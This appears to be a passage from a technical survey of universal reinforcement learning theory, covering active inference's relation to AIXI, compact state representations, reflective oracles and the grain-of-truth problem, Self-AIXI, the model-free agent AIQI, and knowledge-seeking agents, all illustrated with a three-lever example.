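In active inference, the generative process is the loop's actual environment. The agent usually has no access to it and works instead with a generative model, which consists of the agent's own probabilities $q$ for how actions change hidden states and how hidden states produce sensor values. These probabilities depend on unknown parameters $\theta$, which have a prior. Separate groups of parameters describe the sensors, the state changes, and the initial state.

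The model must use the same actions and sensor values as the loop so that the agent can enter its data. Its hidden states $\hat{x}_t$ don't have to match the true states in number or meaning. In the models that Biehl and colleagues study, the agent learns probabilities but not the structure of the network, such as how many hidden states there are or which variables influence which. Biehl and colleagues point out that the agent in Friston and co-workers' 2015 model has even less to learn, because that model contains the true rules for states and sensors, so the agent is uncertain only about the current state.

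The model also includes no causes of the agent's actions. Like a universal agent, the agent treats its actions as interventions and does not predict its own decisions.

The lever problem can be written as such a model in at least two ways. In one, the hidden state consists of the environment's number and the word on the display. If the display starts blank, this gives ten states, because each environment can show five of the six displays, counting the blank one (environment 1 never shows "lose", and environment 2 never shows "win"). The rules are then fully known, and all the uncertainty is about the state. In the other, the environment's number is the parameter $\theta$, and the hidden state is only the display. Both models predict the same percepts. The modeller can choose whether to treat an unknown constant as a state or as a parameter, and the translation into universal reinforcement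 learning depends on this freedom.

### The complete posterior

After a history $h_{<t}$, the agent can use Bayes' rule to compute a joint distribution over everything it has not observed: future sensor values, hidden states at all times, and the parameters. The result depends on what the agent does next, so there is one distribution for each sequence of future actions. Biehl and colleagues call each of them a complete posterior, and Biehl later uses the name "active posterior". Each one splits into two factors:

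$$q(e_{t:T},\hat{x}_{0:T},\theta\mid a_{t:T},h_{<t})=\underbrace{q(e_{t:T},\hat{x}_{t:T}\mid a_{t:T},\hat{x}_{t-1},\theta)}_{\text{predictive factor}}\;\underbrace{q(\hat{x}_{0:t-1},\theta\mid h_{<t})}_{\text{posterior factor}}.$$

The split works because, in this model, the past influences the future only through the latest hidden state and the parameters. The predictive factor gives the consequences of future actions for each possible state and parameter value. It comes from the generative model, and experience never changes it. The posterior factor represents what the agent has learned about the states and parameters, and does not depend on future actions.

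The table below shows the complete posteriors for one further pull, with equal weights on the two environments. The last column is the sum over the two environments.

| Next lever | With environment 1 | With environment 2 | Predicted percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "steady" ½ | "steady" ½ | "steady" 1 |
| B | "win" ½ | "lose" ½ | "win" ½, "lose" ½ |
| C | "heads" ¼, "tails" ¼ | "heads" ¼, "tails" ¼ | "heads" ½, "tails" ½ |

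An objective that rewards learning must use the complete posteriors, not just the predicted percepts, to distinguish B from C, because only B's outcomes correspond to different environments.

Computing the posterior factor exactly takes a lot of computation when the parameters are unknown, because the direct calculation sums over every possible sequence of past hidden states. With ten states and 20 cycles, there are $10^{20}$ sequences. If the parameters are known, the agent can instead update its belief about the latest state each cycle, which takes about 100 multiplications for ten states. Active inference replaces the exact posterior factor with a variational approximation.

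### Taking the history as the hidden state

Biehl and colleagues translate the exact version, before any approximation, in these steps:

1. Let the modelled state be the history so far, $\hat{x}_{t-1}=h_{<t}$.
2. An action and a percept then turn the old state into the new one by adding two entries at the end, $\hat{x}_t=h_{<t}a_te_t$. The agent knows the old history and its own action, so the only part of the new state left to predict is the percept:

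$$q(\hat{x}_t\mid a_t,\hat{x}_{t-1},\theta)=q(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t,\theta).$$

3. The new state already contains the latest percept, so a separate model of the sensors adds nothing. Drop it, together with its parameters.
4. The agent has observed all its past states, so the posterior factor reduces to a belief about the parameters, $q(\theta\mid h_{<t})$.
5. Let each parameter value $\theta$ name an environment $\nu$, and write $w_\nu$ for its current probability. Adding up the possible parameter values gives the prediction for the next percept:

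$$q(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

This is the mixture used in universal reinforcement learning. When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule in the network multiplies each weight $w_\nu$ by $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)/\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$, which is the update that Aslanides and colleagues give for universal agents. The action alone does not change the weights, because neither the model's parameters nor its hidden states influence the agent's actions.

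Suppose the lever agent has pulled A once and now pulls B. Its old state is the history "A, steady". The new state is either "A, steady, B, win" or "A, steady, B, lose". The parameter value for environment 1 gives the "win" history a probability of 1, and the value for environment 2 gives it 0, so the mixture gives it ½. If "win" appears, the weight of environment 1 rises to 1, as in the original calculation without a network.

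The loop's rules are the same at every step, but this does not limit the environments the translated model can represent, because the state includes the length of the history. For example, a fixed rule can make a lever stop working in the hundredth cycle. The initial sensor value $e_0$, which universal reinforcement learning does not have, can be the blank display.

### What the translation proves

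An exact Bayesian agent in the perception-action loop has the same beliefs and makes the same predictions as a Bayesian universal agent with the same prior over the same class of environments. This holds after every history, not only in the long run. The two agents may still act differently, because the result covers only inference.

Biehl and colleagues follow the active-inference literature in scoring sequences of future actions, while universal agents score policies. With two pulls left and equal weights, the best sequence is A, A, worth 1.2, but the best policy starts with B and is worth 1.3. This difference is easy to remove because the complete posteriors for all action sequences together give the probability of each percept after each possible future history, which is enough to evaluate any policy. Biehl and colleagues note that the maximum then has to range over policies instead of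 sequences.

Their derivation also assumes finite sets of states, actions and sensor values, and a final time step. The final step is a mild restriction for prediction, because the beliefs in cycle $t$ depend only on the first $t-1$ cycles. The two agents therefore agree however late the last step comes. An infinite sum of rewards, however, requires a further argument about limits. The universal class also includes programs that stop producing output, while the probabilities in a Bayesian network always add up to one. To include these programs, the network would need an additional sensor value for "no further percept" and a rule for its reward.

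Another difference is that models in the loop often have a prior over a continuum, such as all win probabilities between 0 and 1, so the mixture is an integral instead of a sum. The update rule stays the same, but no single value has positive weight, so the constant bound on excess log loss no longer follows. With a uniform prior over the win probability, the excess after $t$ pulls is at most $\log_2(t+1)$ bits, or about 10 bits after 1,000 pulls. This bound keeps growing with $t$, whereas a universal mixture has a bound that stays fixed for each computable win probability.

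### The prior that the translation leaves open

The largest gap in the translation is the prior. Using the history as the state lets the model represent any history-based environment, but it doesn't make the agent good at learning one.

A common choice for models with hidden states is an independent prior for each combination of state and action. This works if states recur, because each visit improves the estimate for that state. It fails when the states are histories, because the agent sees each history at most once and so always predicts from a combination for which it has no data. If the prior treats the five lever percepts alike, then after pulling A 20 times and seeing "steady" each time, the agent still gives "steady" a probability of 1/5, even though its Bayesian updates are all correct.

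A model with a single state does much better here. If it starts with a uniform prior over the percept probabilities for each lever, it predicts "steady" with probability $(20+1)/(20+5)=0.84$ after the same 20 pulls. But it can represent only environments in which the past makes no difference. If a lever gives a reward only on the second of two consecutive pulls, this model converges to an average frequency and cannot represent the rule.

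A universal prior avoids both failures by linking the predictions for different histories. A short program that always outputs "steady" after A makes that prediction for every history, so each success raises the prediction's weight in all of them. The network could use such a prior over its parameters $\theta$, but nothing in the loop gives a reason to choose it. An active-inference agent with a small, fixed set of hidden states is therefore a Bayesian agent for a small class of environments, and the results on universal prediction apply to it only if the true environment is in that class.

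### From histories back to hidden states

Conversely, any history-based environment $\nu$ can be written as a model with hidden states. The state is the history so far. Each action extends the history by that action and a percept drawn from $\nu$, and the sensor shows the latest percept. The resulting loop produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\nu$. Aslanides and colleagues describe environments in this form, with a hidden state that contains everything relevant to the future, and note that this assumption loses no generality.

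*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) notes that using the whole history as the state is always sufficient but not very useful, because an environment described this way is hard or impossible to learn. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the current position is enough. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats a state as a label for some features of the history, and notes that the most recent percept is a sufficient label if the environment is a Markov decision process. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) states that a good label should make the next state depend, at least approximately, only on the present state and action. The rewards have to stay the same, since the agent's goal depends on them.

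*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) defines the most compact states that preserve all predictions of future observations. Two histories belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every sequence of future actions. This construction comes from computational mechanics, which studies how much of its past a process has to store. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) adds that an observer who knows the current state and sees the next symbol also knows the next state. An agent can therefore keep track of its state without going back to the full history.

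For the lever agent's mixture there are three such states: it has not yet pulled B, it has seen "win", or it has seen "lose". With the noisy lever B, which gives "win" with probability 0.8 or 0.2, the state is the number of wins minus the number of losses. The saving grows quickly with time:

| After ten cycles | Original lever B | Noisy lever B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 2,038,103 | 9,765,625 |
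| States needed for exact prediction | 3 | 21 |

Each environment on its own has only one state, since its levers always behave the same way. The extra states describe what the agent knows. An agent learning an unknown environment therefore faces the same problem as one planning in a known environment with a hidden state. Both can plan using their current belief instead of the history.

Some environments need infinitely many states. If a lever gives a reward only when the agent has pulled levers A and B equally often, the state has to include the difference between the two counts, which can be any whole number.

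### What compact states save

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves that planning with compact states can be exact. If a map from histories to states keeps enough information for the next state and reward to depend only on the current state and action, the smaller problem over states has the same optimal values and actions as the original. The proof compares the Bellman equations of the two problems. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the value of an action in the smaller problem and its value after a corresponding history. Both equations add the same expected reward to a later value discounted by $\gamma<1$. The later values differ by at most $\delta$, so $\delta\le\gamma\delta$, which is possible only if $\delta=0$.

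The computing time for the small problem grows as a polynomial in the number of states. To plan ten pulls of the original levers by going through the tree of histories, the agent has to consider about two million possible futures. With three states, it needs 90 one-step calculations, one for each state, lever and cycle. An infinite horizon becomes manageable too. With $\gamma=0.9$ and values scaled by $1-\gamma$, an agent that has seen "win" has a value of 1 and one that has seen "lose" has a value of 0.6. An agent that has not yet tried B gets

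$$0.1\times0.5+0.9\,\big(\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0.6\big)=0.77$$

from trying it, against 0.6 from pulling A forever.

A universal mixture does not allow a comparable reduction, because two different histories will generally leave the programs with different weights. The predictions then differ slightly, so the histories cannot be merged exactly. Approximate merging is more promising. With the noisy lever B, leads of eight and nine wins give environment 1 weights of 0.999985 and 0.999996, a difference that hardly affects any decision. Hutter shows that merging can work even if the current merged state is no longer enough to predict the next one, as long as all histories in a group have approximately the same optimal values.

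This limits the number of states, however complicated the environment is. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the agent rounds them to multiples of 0.05, there are at most $21^3=9{,}261$ combinations of values for three levers. The loss in reward can exceed the rounding error because errors accumulate over later cycles, so high accuracy requires finer rounding. The more serious difficulty is that grouping histories by their optimal values requires knowing those values, which the agent was trying to compute. Hutter considers it unclear in advance whether the result leads to better algorithms, though he also works out how to learn the small problem from experience.

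Compactness may also depend on how the agent behaves. Baltieri and colleagues describe an environment with a single hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with a fair coin flip, another leaves it unchanged, and the sensor reads it with some errors. The environment has only two hidden states, but predicting it exactly requires infinitely many states, because an agent that leaves the bit unchanged can keep collecting readings and reach ever more extreme beliefs. When they connect this environment to a controller that leaves the bit unchanged at most twice before flipping the coin again, five states are enough to predict everything the combined system does.

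Those five states give no prediction for leaving the bit unchanged a third time in a row, since the controller never does so. Baltieri and colleagues send every such action to an extra state that stands for "outside the model". A universal agent can't plan with this kind of model, because it has to compare actions it has never taken. One state is enough to predict the whole life of a lever agent that always pulls A, but that state contains no information about lever B.

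## Letting the agent predict its own actions and returns

AIXI predicts its percepts but not its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind and matter, because nothing in the environment can change the rule by which it acts. That assumption is false for any agent that runs on a physical machine, and it causes problems when the environment contains other agents that reason about this one.

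### An agent that stands outside its world

Suppose the lever agent knows that it is in environment 2, where A pays 0.6. A new lever D pays 0.7 the first time and nothing after that, but it also damages the computer that runs the agent, which then pulls C for ever. With $\gamma=0.5$ and values scaled by $1-\gamma$, AIXI's rule values D at

$$0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.6=0.65,$$

because it assumes that the agent will go on choosing the best lever. Pulling A for ever is worth 0.6, so the agent pulls D, and its true value turns out to be 0.35. The agent was right about what every lever pays and wrong only about its own later actions.

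An environment can also contain a prediction of the agent's actions. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) points out that in AIXI's framework the reward for an action cannot depend on how likely the agent was to take it. A real machine might contain a device that uses the agent's program to predict its choice and lets B give a reward only when it predicts that the agent will pull A. To predict AIXI this way, the environment would have to compute AIXI's action, which no program can do. An environment that contains a second AIXI may lie outside AIXI's class of environments for the same reason, and then the bounds on prediction error no longer apply.

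### The grain-of-truth problem

When several agents learn about one another, each agent's environment consists of the other agents' policies and the game, which turns everyone's actions into percepts. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a known, infinitely repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing only its own policy. The proof assumes that each player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some weight to the policies the other players actually follow.

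This is hard to arrange because the other players are also choosing best responses to their own priors. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) require a class of policies in which no player gives probability zero to something that can happen, and which contains a Bayes-optimal policy for each player's beliefs about the class.

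A small class can contain its own best responses. In one example, two agents each have two new levers. Lever A gives the other agent 0.6, and lever B gives 0.2 to the agent that pulls it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent gains 0.2 by pulling B whatever the other does, yet both get 0.6 if both pull A and only 0.2 if both pull B. The class contains only "grim triggers", which pull A until a chosen cycle or until the other agent pulls B, and then pull B for ever. After the first B, each agent is certain that the other will keep pulling B, so B is the best response. Before that, an agent with $\gamma=0.5$ that expects the other to switch in cycle 10 does best to switch in cycle 9. Both responses are grim triggers, so they belong to the class, though it contains few other policies.

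The class of all computable policies is much richer, but it fails. The game of matching pennies shows why. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ.

1. Suppose that a deterministic program plays Bayes-optimally as player 1, with a prior over all computable opponents.
2. A second program can run the first one and always choose the opposite side. This opponent is computable, so it has positive weight in the prior.
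3. Against it, player 1 loses every round. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the value of its own policy, so the value that player 1 expects must approach 0.
4. But flipping a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so a Bayes-optimal player must always expect at least ½. This contradicts step 3.

Giving all the players a halting oracle doesn't help, since the same argument works for programs that use the oracle. Other impossibility results followed Kalai and Lehrer's paper, and Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published the first solution for a broad class in 2016.

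### How a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction

Their solution uses a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced a year earlier. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about randomised programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A query names a program $T$, a history $x$, an action $\alpha$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs $\alpha$ after $x$ with probability greater than $p$. For each $T$ and $x$ there are probabilities $q_\alpha$ that add up to one, and the oracle answers

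- yes if $p<q_\alpha$,
- no if $p>q_\alpha$,
- either, possibly at random, if $p=q_\alpha$.

If $T$ always produces an action, $q_\alpha$ is the true probability of $\alpha$. If $T$ sometimes runs forever, the oracle divides the missing probability among the actions. A program can approximate $q_\alpha$ by using each query to halve the range in which it lies. Ten queries narrow that range to a width of 1/1,024.

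The oracle's freedom to randomise at $p=q_\alpha$ blocks the matching-pennies argument. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output heads with probability above ½ and then does the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would never output heads, and always answering no would be wrong, because it would always output heads. The oracle must therefore answer yes with probability ½, which makes the probability of heads exactly ½, where a random answer is allowed.

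The oracle also lets an agent choose between actions of nearly equal value. For actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with optimal values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1, Wyeth and colleagues build a program that outputs $\alpha$ with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\big),$$

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds ½. In the original three-lever problem with equal weights and $\gamma=0.5$, trying B first is worth 0.65 and A is worth 0.6. The program's probability is 0.525 and the oracle selects B. If environment 1 had weight 3/7, the two levers would tie at 0.6 and the oracle might select either, which would be fine because both would be optimal. An ordinary approximation of AIXI can switch between tied actions for ever, but here one query settles the matter.

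A policy is reflective-oracle computable if a program with access to the oracle can produce its action probabilities. This class includes all computable policies. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, in a computable game, the best response to policies in the class is also in the class. They also construct a policy in the class that dominates all the others, so a player can use it to model an unknown opponent. The class satisfies the grain-of-truth condition.

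In a known repeated game where everyone sees all actions, Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, this means playing randomly, although a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise to be optimal. At the equilibrium, both players are indifferent between heads and tails.

When the game itself is unknown, Bayesian players may stop exploring too early, as AIXI can. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling in this case and show that each player's probability of being within $\varepsilon$ of its best response goes to 1.

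The main assumption is that every player consults the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can differ in how they break ties and fill in missing probabilities, so sharing one gives the players a common reference point. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their result is only as natural as this assumption. Agents built separately would have no obvious way to agree on an oracle.

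Computation is a lesser problem in principle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a limit-computable reflective oracle, so programs can approximate the agents in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter note that this result is better than any proved for exact AIXI. They still consider the assumption of unlimited computation a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

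### Self-AIXI and improvement one step at a time

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which predicts its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, write the second mixture as

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

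After each action, Bayes' rule raises the weight $\omega$ of the policies that predicted it well. To choose its next action, Self-AIXI computes $Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)$, the value in $\xi$ of taking action $a$ now and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts, and takes the action with the highest value. AIXI's formula has a maximum in every future cycle, whereas this one has only a single maximum, over the present action. Planning gives way to a series of one-step improvements on the agent's predicted behaviour. (Hayashi and Takahashi also add a penalty term, which they interpret as empowerment.)

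Self-prediction can help the agent avoid the damaging lever D. If the agent assigns probability $v$ to its pulling C forever after D, then D is worth $0.65-0.3v$, and the agent avoids it when $v$ is above 1/6. But the agent can't learn $v$ by experiment without suffering the damage, so the prior has to supply it. The optimality proofs don't cover this case, because they assume that every action comes from the agent's own rule.

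Self-prediction also creates a new way to get stuck. Return to equal weights on environments 1 and 2, and suppose $\zeta$ predicts that after "win" the agent will stay with B for ever with probability $s$, and that it will otherwise pull A for ever. Trying B is then worth

$$0.25+0.5\,\big[\tfrac12(0.6+0.4s)+\tfrac12\times0.6\big]=0.55+0.1s,$$

so the agent pulls A if $s$ is below ½. It sees no point in learning about B because it doubts that it would use the information. Each pull of A then supports the policies that always pull A. AIXI avoids this particular trap because it plans its own response to "win", which makes B worth 0.65.

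Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's value approaches the optimum in its mixture. Kim and Lee, following a criticism by Wyeth, object that the proof depends on unjustified conditions, including one called off-policy sensibility. They fix this by making the agent, with a small fixed probability $\tau$, pick an action uniformly at random. In environment 1 of the example, one accidental pull of B is enough to make the agent pull B again, which starts to change its self-model. This is because, after "win", B gives a reward of 1 immediately and is worth at least 0.8 even if the agent expects to return to A. The modified agent's shortfall from the best policy eventually stays below a margin that depends on $\tau$.

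Both versions need the agent's own policy to be in the class that $\zeta$ averages over. Meeting this requirement is the grain-of-truth problem for a single agent, which Wyeth and colleagues solve with reflective oracles. Self-AIXI still has independent priors over environments and policies, so observing which action it takes does not change its beliefs about its environment.

### AIQI and the prediction of returns

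Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), does without the environment model as well. It predicts the value of each action, usually written Q, which is how much reward will follow, and chooses accordingly. This makes it model-free, like many practical reinforcement learning algorithms. Kim and Lee describe it as the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments.

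It predicts the discounted reward over the next $H$ cycles, rounded down to one of $M$ levels:

$$z_t=\frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H}\rfloor}{M},\qquad R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, $H=3$ and $M=10$, three pulls of A in a row have a return of 0.525, which AIQI records as 0.5. Three wins from B have a return of 0.875, which it records as 0.8.

An ordinary sequence predictor would learn from the returns of all past cycles, but the latest ones are not yet known. The return of cycle 12 in this example includes the rewards of cycles 13 and 14. AIQI therefore inserts returns into its history only once every $N$ cycles, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. If $N=4$, the predictor for cycle 13 sees the returns of cycles 1, 5 and 9, the last of which was complete after cycle 11. A separate predictor handles cycle 14, using the returns of cycles 2, 6 and 10, so four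 predictors take turns. In each cycle, AIQI does the following:

1. Take the predictor whose turn it is and insert its past returns into the history. Each new return updates the predictor's weights by Bayes' rule.
2. For each available action, compute the probability of every possible return and average them to get an estimated value.
3. With probability $1-\tau$, take the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise, choose uniformly among all actions.

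AIQI never simulates a future percept.

### What AIQI is guaranteed to achieve

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which is strong asymptotic optimality with a remaining shortfall of up to $\varepsilon$ allowed. The designer can choose any positive $\varepsilon$, but a smaller one needs finer settings:

| Setting for $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.9$ |
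|---|---|---|
| Largest exploration rate $\tau$ | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Smallest number of return levels $M$ | 200 | 1,000 |
| Return horizon $H$ | 8 | 66 |
| Smallest period $N$ | 14 | 104 |

The proof first shows that AIQI's predictions become accurate along its own path. Random exploration extends this accuracy to other paths, because any sequence of $k$ actions has probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^k$. The estimated values therefore converge to the true values of AIQI's own policy, up to small errors from rounding and the finite horizon, and AIQI almost always takes the action with the highest value.

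That leaves the possibility that a change of several actions would help where no single change does. Let $\delta_\infty$ be the shortfall from the best policy, and $\delta_1$ the most that AIQI could gain by changing only its present action. Kim and Lee show that

$$\delta_\infty(h)\;\le\;\delta_1(h)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\infty(h')\big],$$

where $h'$ is the history one cycle later, after a suitable action. Applying this $L$ times multiplies the unknown last term by $\gamma^L$ and leaves a sum of one-step gains, which are all small. The period $N$ has to exceed $H$ to leave room for these $L$ steps.

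With three levers and the settings for $\gamma=0.5$, $L$ is 7, and the lower bound on the probability of a particular seven-action sequence is about $4\times10^{-20}$. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and this small bound suggests that the agent could need an extremely large number of steps before the proof guarantees anything useful.

Constant exploration lets AIQI pass a test that AIXI fails, but it is dangerous in environments with traps. If a fourth lever permanently stopped all payments, AIQI with $\tau=0.005$ would pull it at random once every 800 cycles on average, however bad it expected the result to be.

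AIQI also learns poorly from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove that it need not be self-optimising when another policy produces the history, even if AIXI would be. In their counterexample, put in terms of levers, each episode has two pulls. Pulling B twice earns a reward of 1 at the end, B followed by another lever earns 0, and starting with any other lever earns 0.3. After a first B, the previous operator pulled B again only 15 per cent of the time. The average reward after a first B was therefore 0.15, compared with 0.3 for the other levers, so AIQI avoids B when it takes over. An agent with a model of the environment can work out that pulling B twice earns 1, but AIQI has learned the value of a first B when the operator chooses the second pull.

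Discarding the environment model doesn't remove the grain-of-truth problem either. AIQI's returns depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictions of those returns. The class of return-predictors must therefore contain the correct one for AIQI itself, and Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to provide such a class. AIXI has no such requirement because it doesn't predict its own behaviour. If several AIQI agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition for the environments they create for one another, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

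### AIQI in three small games

Kim and Lee also ran a computable version, AIQI-CTW. Its return predictors use context tree weighting, a fast method that averages over models with different lengths of memory. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that models the environment with context tree weighting and plans by sampling possible futures. The tasks were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it, a poker game with three cards, and finding a goal on a 4×4 grid.

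Over eight runs of each task, AIQI-CTW performed better than MC-AIXI-CTW for a given amount of running time, mostly because it spends no time planning. AIQI-CTW took 100,000 steps in each run, while MC-AIXI-CTW took 10,000. Kim and Lee also reduced MC-AIXI-CTW's planning on the grid to keep the running time manageable, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with far more computation. The comparison is therefore good evidence that AIQI needs little computation on small problems, but it does not test the theorem, because the experiments set $N=H$, which the theorem does not allow.

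### One prior over actions and percepts

Self-AIXI predicts its actions and its percepts separately, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a single prior over both. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a rule that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Learning about the environment can then change what the agent expects itself to do, and its own actions can be evidence about other agents.

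The prisoner's dilemma above shows the difference. Pulling lever A gives the other agent 0.6, and pulling lever B gives the agent itself 0.2. Suppose two copies of an agent play once, and each assigns probability $c$ to the other making the same choice. Pulling A then has expected return $0.6c$, and pulling B has expected return $0.2+0.6(1-c)$, so A is better if $c$ is above 2/3. An agent that treats its action as an intervention assigns the same probability to the other pulling A whichever lever it pulls itself. It therefore always pulls B, and the two copies get 0.2 each instead of the 0.6 each they would get if both pulled A.

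This is evidential reasoning, the same kind that misled the agent with two joint hypotheses about lever B. Both of those hypotheses were wrong about how the agent decides, so pulling the lever gave it no real evidence about the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other copy runs the same calculation, so the two copies' actions really are correlated. A joint prior therefore needs a grain of truth about how the agent decides. The paper uses reflective oracles to obtain one, for a class that includes all computable universes.

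The paper also argues that a universal prior makes agents expect such similarities. Describing a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit policy requires specifying the policy only once, while two unrelated policies of that length take about 2,000 bits. The prior therefore favours the copy over any particular unrelated policy by a factor of roughly $2^{1000}$. But there are vastly more unrelated policies, so this alone does not make $c$ high enough for cooperation. The paper proves a weaker claim, that the agent's policy and its environment always share some information under such a prior.

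Agents of this kind converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. These beliefs can stay wrong about actions that the agent doesn't take. For example, an agent that always pulls B may wrongly believe that its copy would still pull B if the agent pulled A, and it would never see evidence against this. The paper also defines a stricter "embedded equilibrium" that uses the true similarities, but the convergence result is for the subjective one.

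The paper objects that model-free learning improves a policy on past data while other learning agents keep changing. AIQI weakens this objection because its predictors can use the whole history to predict these changes. But AIQI agents converge to Nash equilibria, and the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round dilemma is for both to pull B. If the same two agents play forever, each can threaten to pull B permanently after the other's first B, which makes cooperation a Nash equilibrium whenever $\gamma$ is at least 1/3. The joint prior matters most when the agents meet only once, or too rarely for such threats to work.

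## Replacing reward with an intrinsic motivation

AIXI, Self-AIXI and AIQI all need somebody outside the agent to supply the reward. But a designer can replace AIXI's reward with another objective and keep its prior and planner, because the mixture $\xi$ predicts percepts regardless of the objective, and expectimax can maximise any score that depends on the history.

### Scoring histories and scoring beliefs

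A utility agent gives each history a score $u(h_{1:k})$ and follows the policy with the highest expected total,

$$V^{\pi,u}_\xi(h_{<t})=\mathbb{E}^\pi_\xi\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{m}u(h_{1:k})\;\middle|\;h_{<t}\right],$$

with discount weights if the lifetime is infinite. Aslanides and colleagues point out that their knowledge-seeking agents differ from the standard Bayesian agent only in $u$.

Work on the perception-action loop defines objectives differently. For Biehl and colleagues, an intrinsic motivation is a function $\mathfrak{M}$ that takes the agent's complete posteriors and a sequence of future actions and returns a number:

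$$\mathfrak{M}\big(q(\cdot\mid\cdot,h_{<t}),\,a_{t:T}\big)\in\mathbb{R}.$$

Once the prior is fixed, the history determines the complete posteriors, so any score of the agent's beliefs is also a score of its history. A universal agent can use this score as $u$.

Replacing reward with a knowledge-seeking motivation makes the prior part of the objective. Two knowledge seekers with different priors want different things, because a percept that surprises one may not surprise the other, whereas reward seekers want the same rewards whatever their priors. The change also limits the use of Thompson sampling, which draws one environment and treats it as certain. A lever agent that has drawn environment 1 therefore expects to learn nothing from B. For this reason, Biehl and colleagues exclude objectives that score beliefs about the environment from Thompson sampling.

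The definition is so broad that ordinary reward meets its condition. The reward is part of the sensor value, so expected reward is also a function of the complete posteriors. Biehl and colleagues present the condition as necessary but not sufficient. They also assume that a motivation depends only on the agent's current model, not on the exact past. That would exclude a goal such as seeing each word once. But if the history serves as the hidden state, the complete posterior contains the whole past and the restriction has no effect.

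The translation works best for scores that add up over cycles. If $w_k$ is the belief after cycle $k$, the entropy reductions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{m}\big[\mathrm{Ent}(w_{k-1})-\mathrm{Ent}(w_k)\big]=\mathrm{Ent}(w_{t-1})-\mathrm{Ent}(w_m).$$

An agent that collects information cycle by cycle therefore maximises the total information it will have by the end. Empowerment and predictive information do not split into per-cycle amounts in this way, and using them to score histories can produce a different agent from using them to score action sequences.

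### Three knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, introduced the first of these agents in 2011. He wanted an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely, and he placed it halfway between Solomonoff's passive predictor and AIXI. There are now three versions, with these scores for a percept $e$ after a given history and action:

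| Agent | Score of the percept | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Square | $-\xi(e)$ | $-\sum_e\xi(e)^2$ |
| Shannon | $-\log_2\xi(e)$ | entropy of the percept |
| Relative-entropy | $\mathrm{Ent}(w)-\mathrm{Ent}(w\mid e)$ | expected information gain |

The square and Shannon agents seek percepts that had a low probability under their mixture. The square score lies between −1 and 0. The Shannon score has no upper limit for a single percept, but its expected value is at most the logarithm of the number of possible percepts. For the five words of the three-lever machine, that maximum is about 2.3 bits. The relative-entropy agent seeks changes in its belief about the environment.

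The entropy difference in the last row is undefined for a universal prior, because the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ fall so slowly that the prior has infinite entropy, and the score subtracts one infinite number from another. The relative entropy of the new belief from the old one avoids this problem, because it is at most $-\log_2\xi(e)$ for any single percept. In expectation, the two measures give the same information gain wherever both are finite. Leike and Hutter define the agent's value with relative entropies between each environment's predictions and the mixture's, which also stay finite over a finite lifetime.

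With equal weights on the two environments, one pull has these expected scores:

| Lever | Square | Shannon | Relative-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

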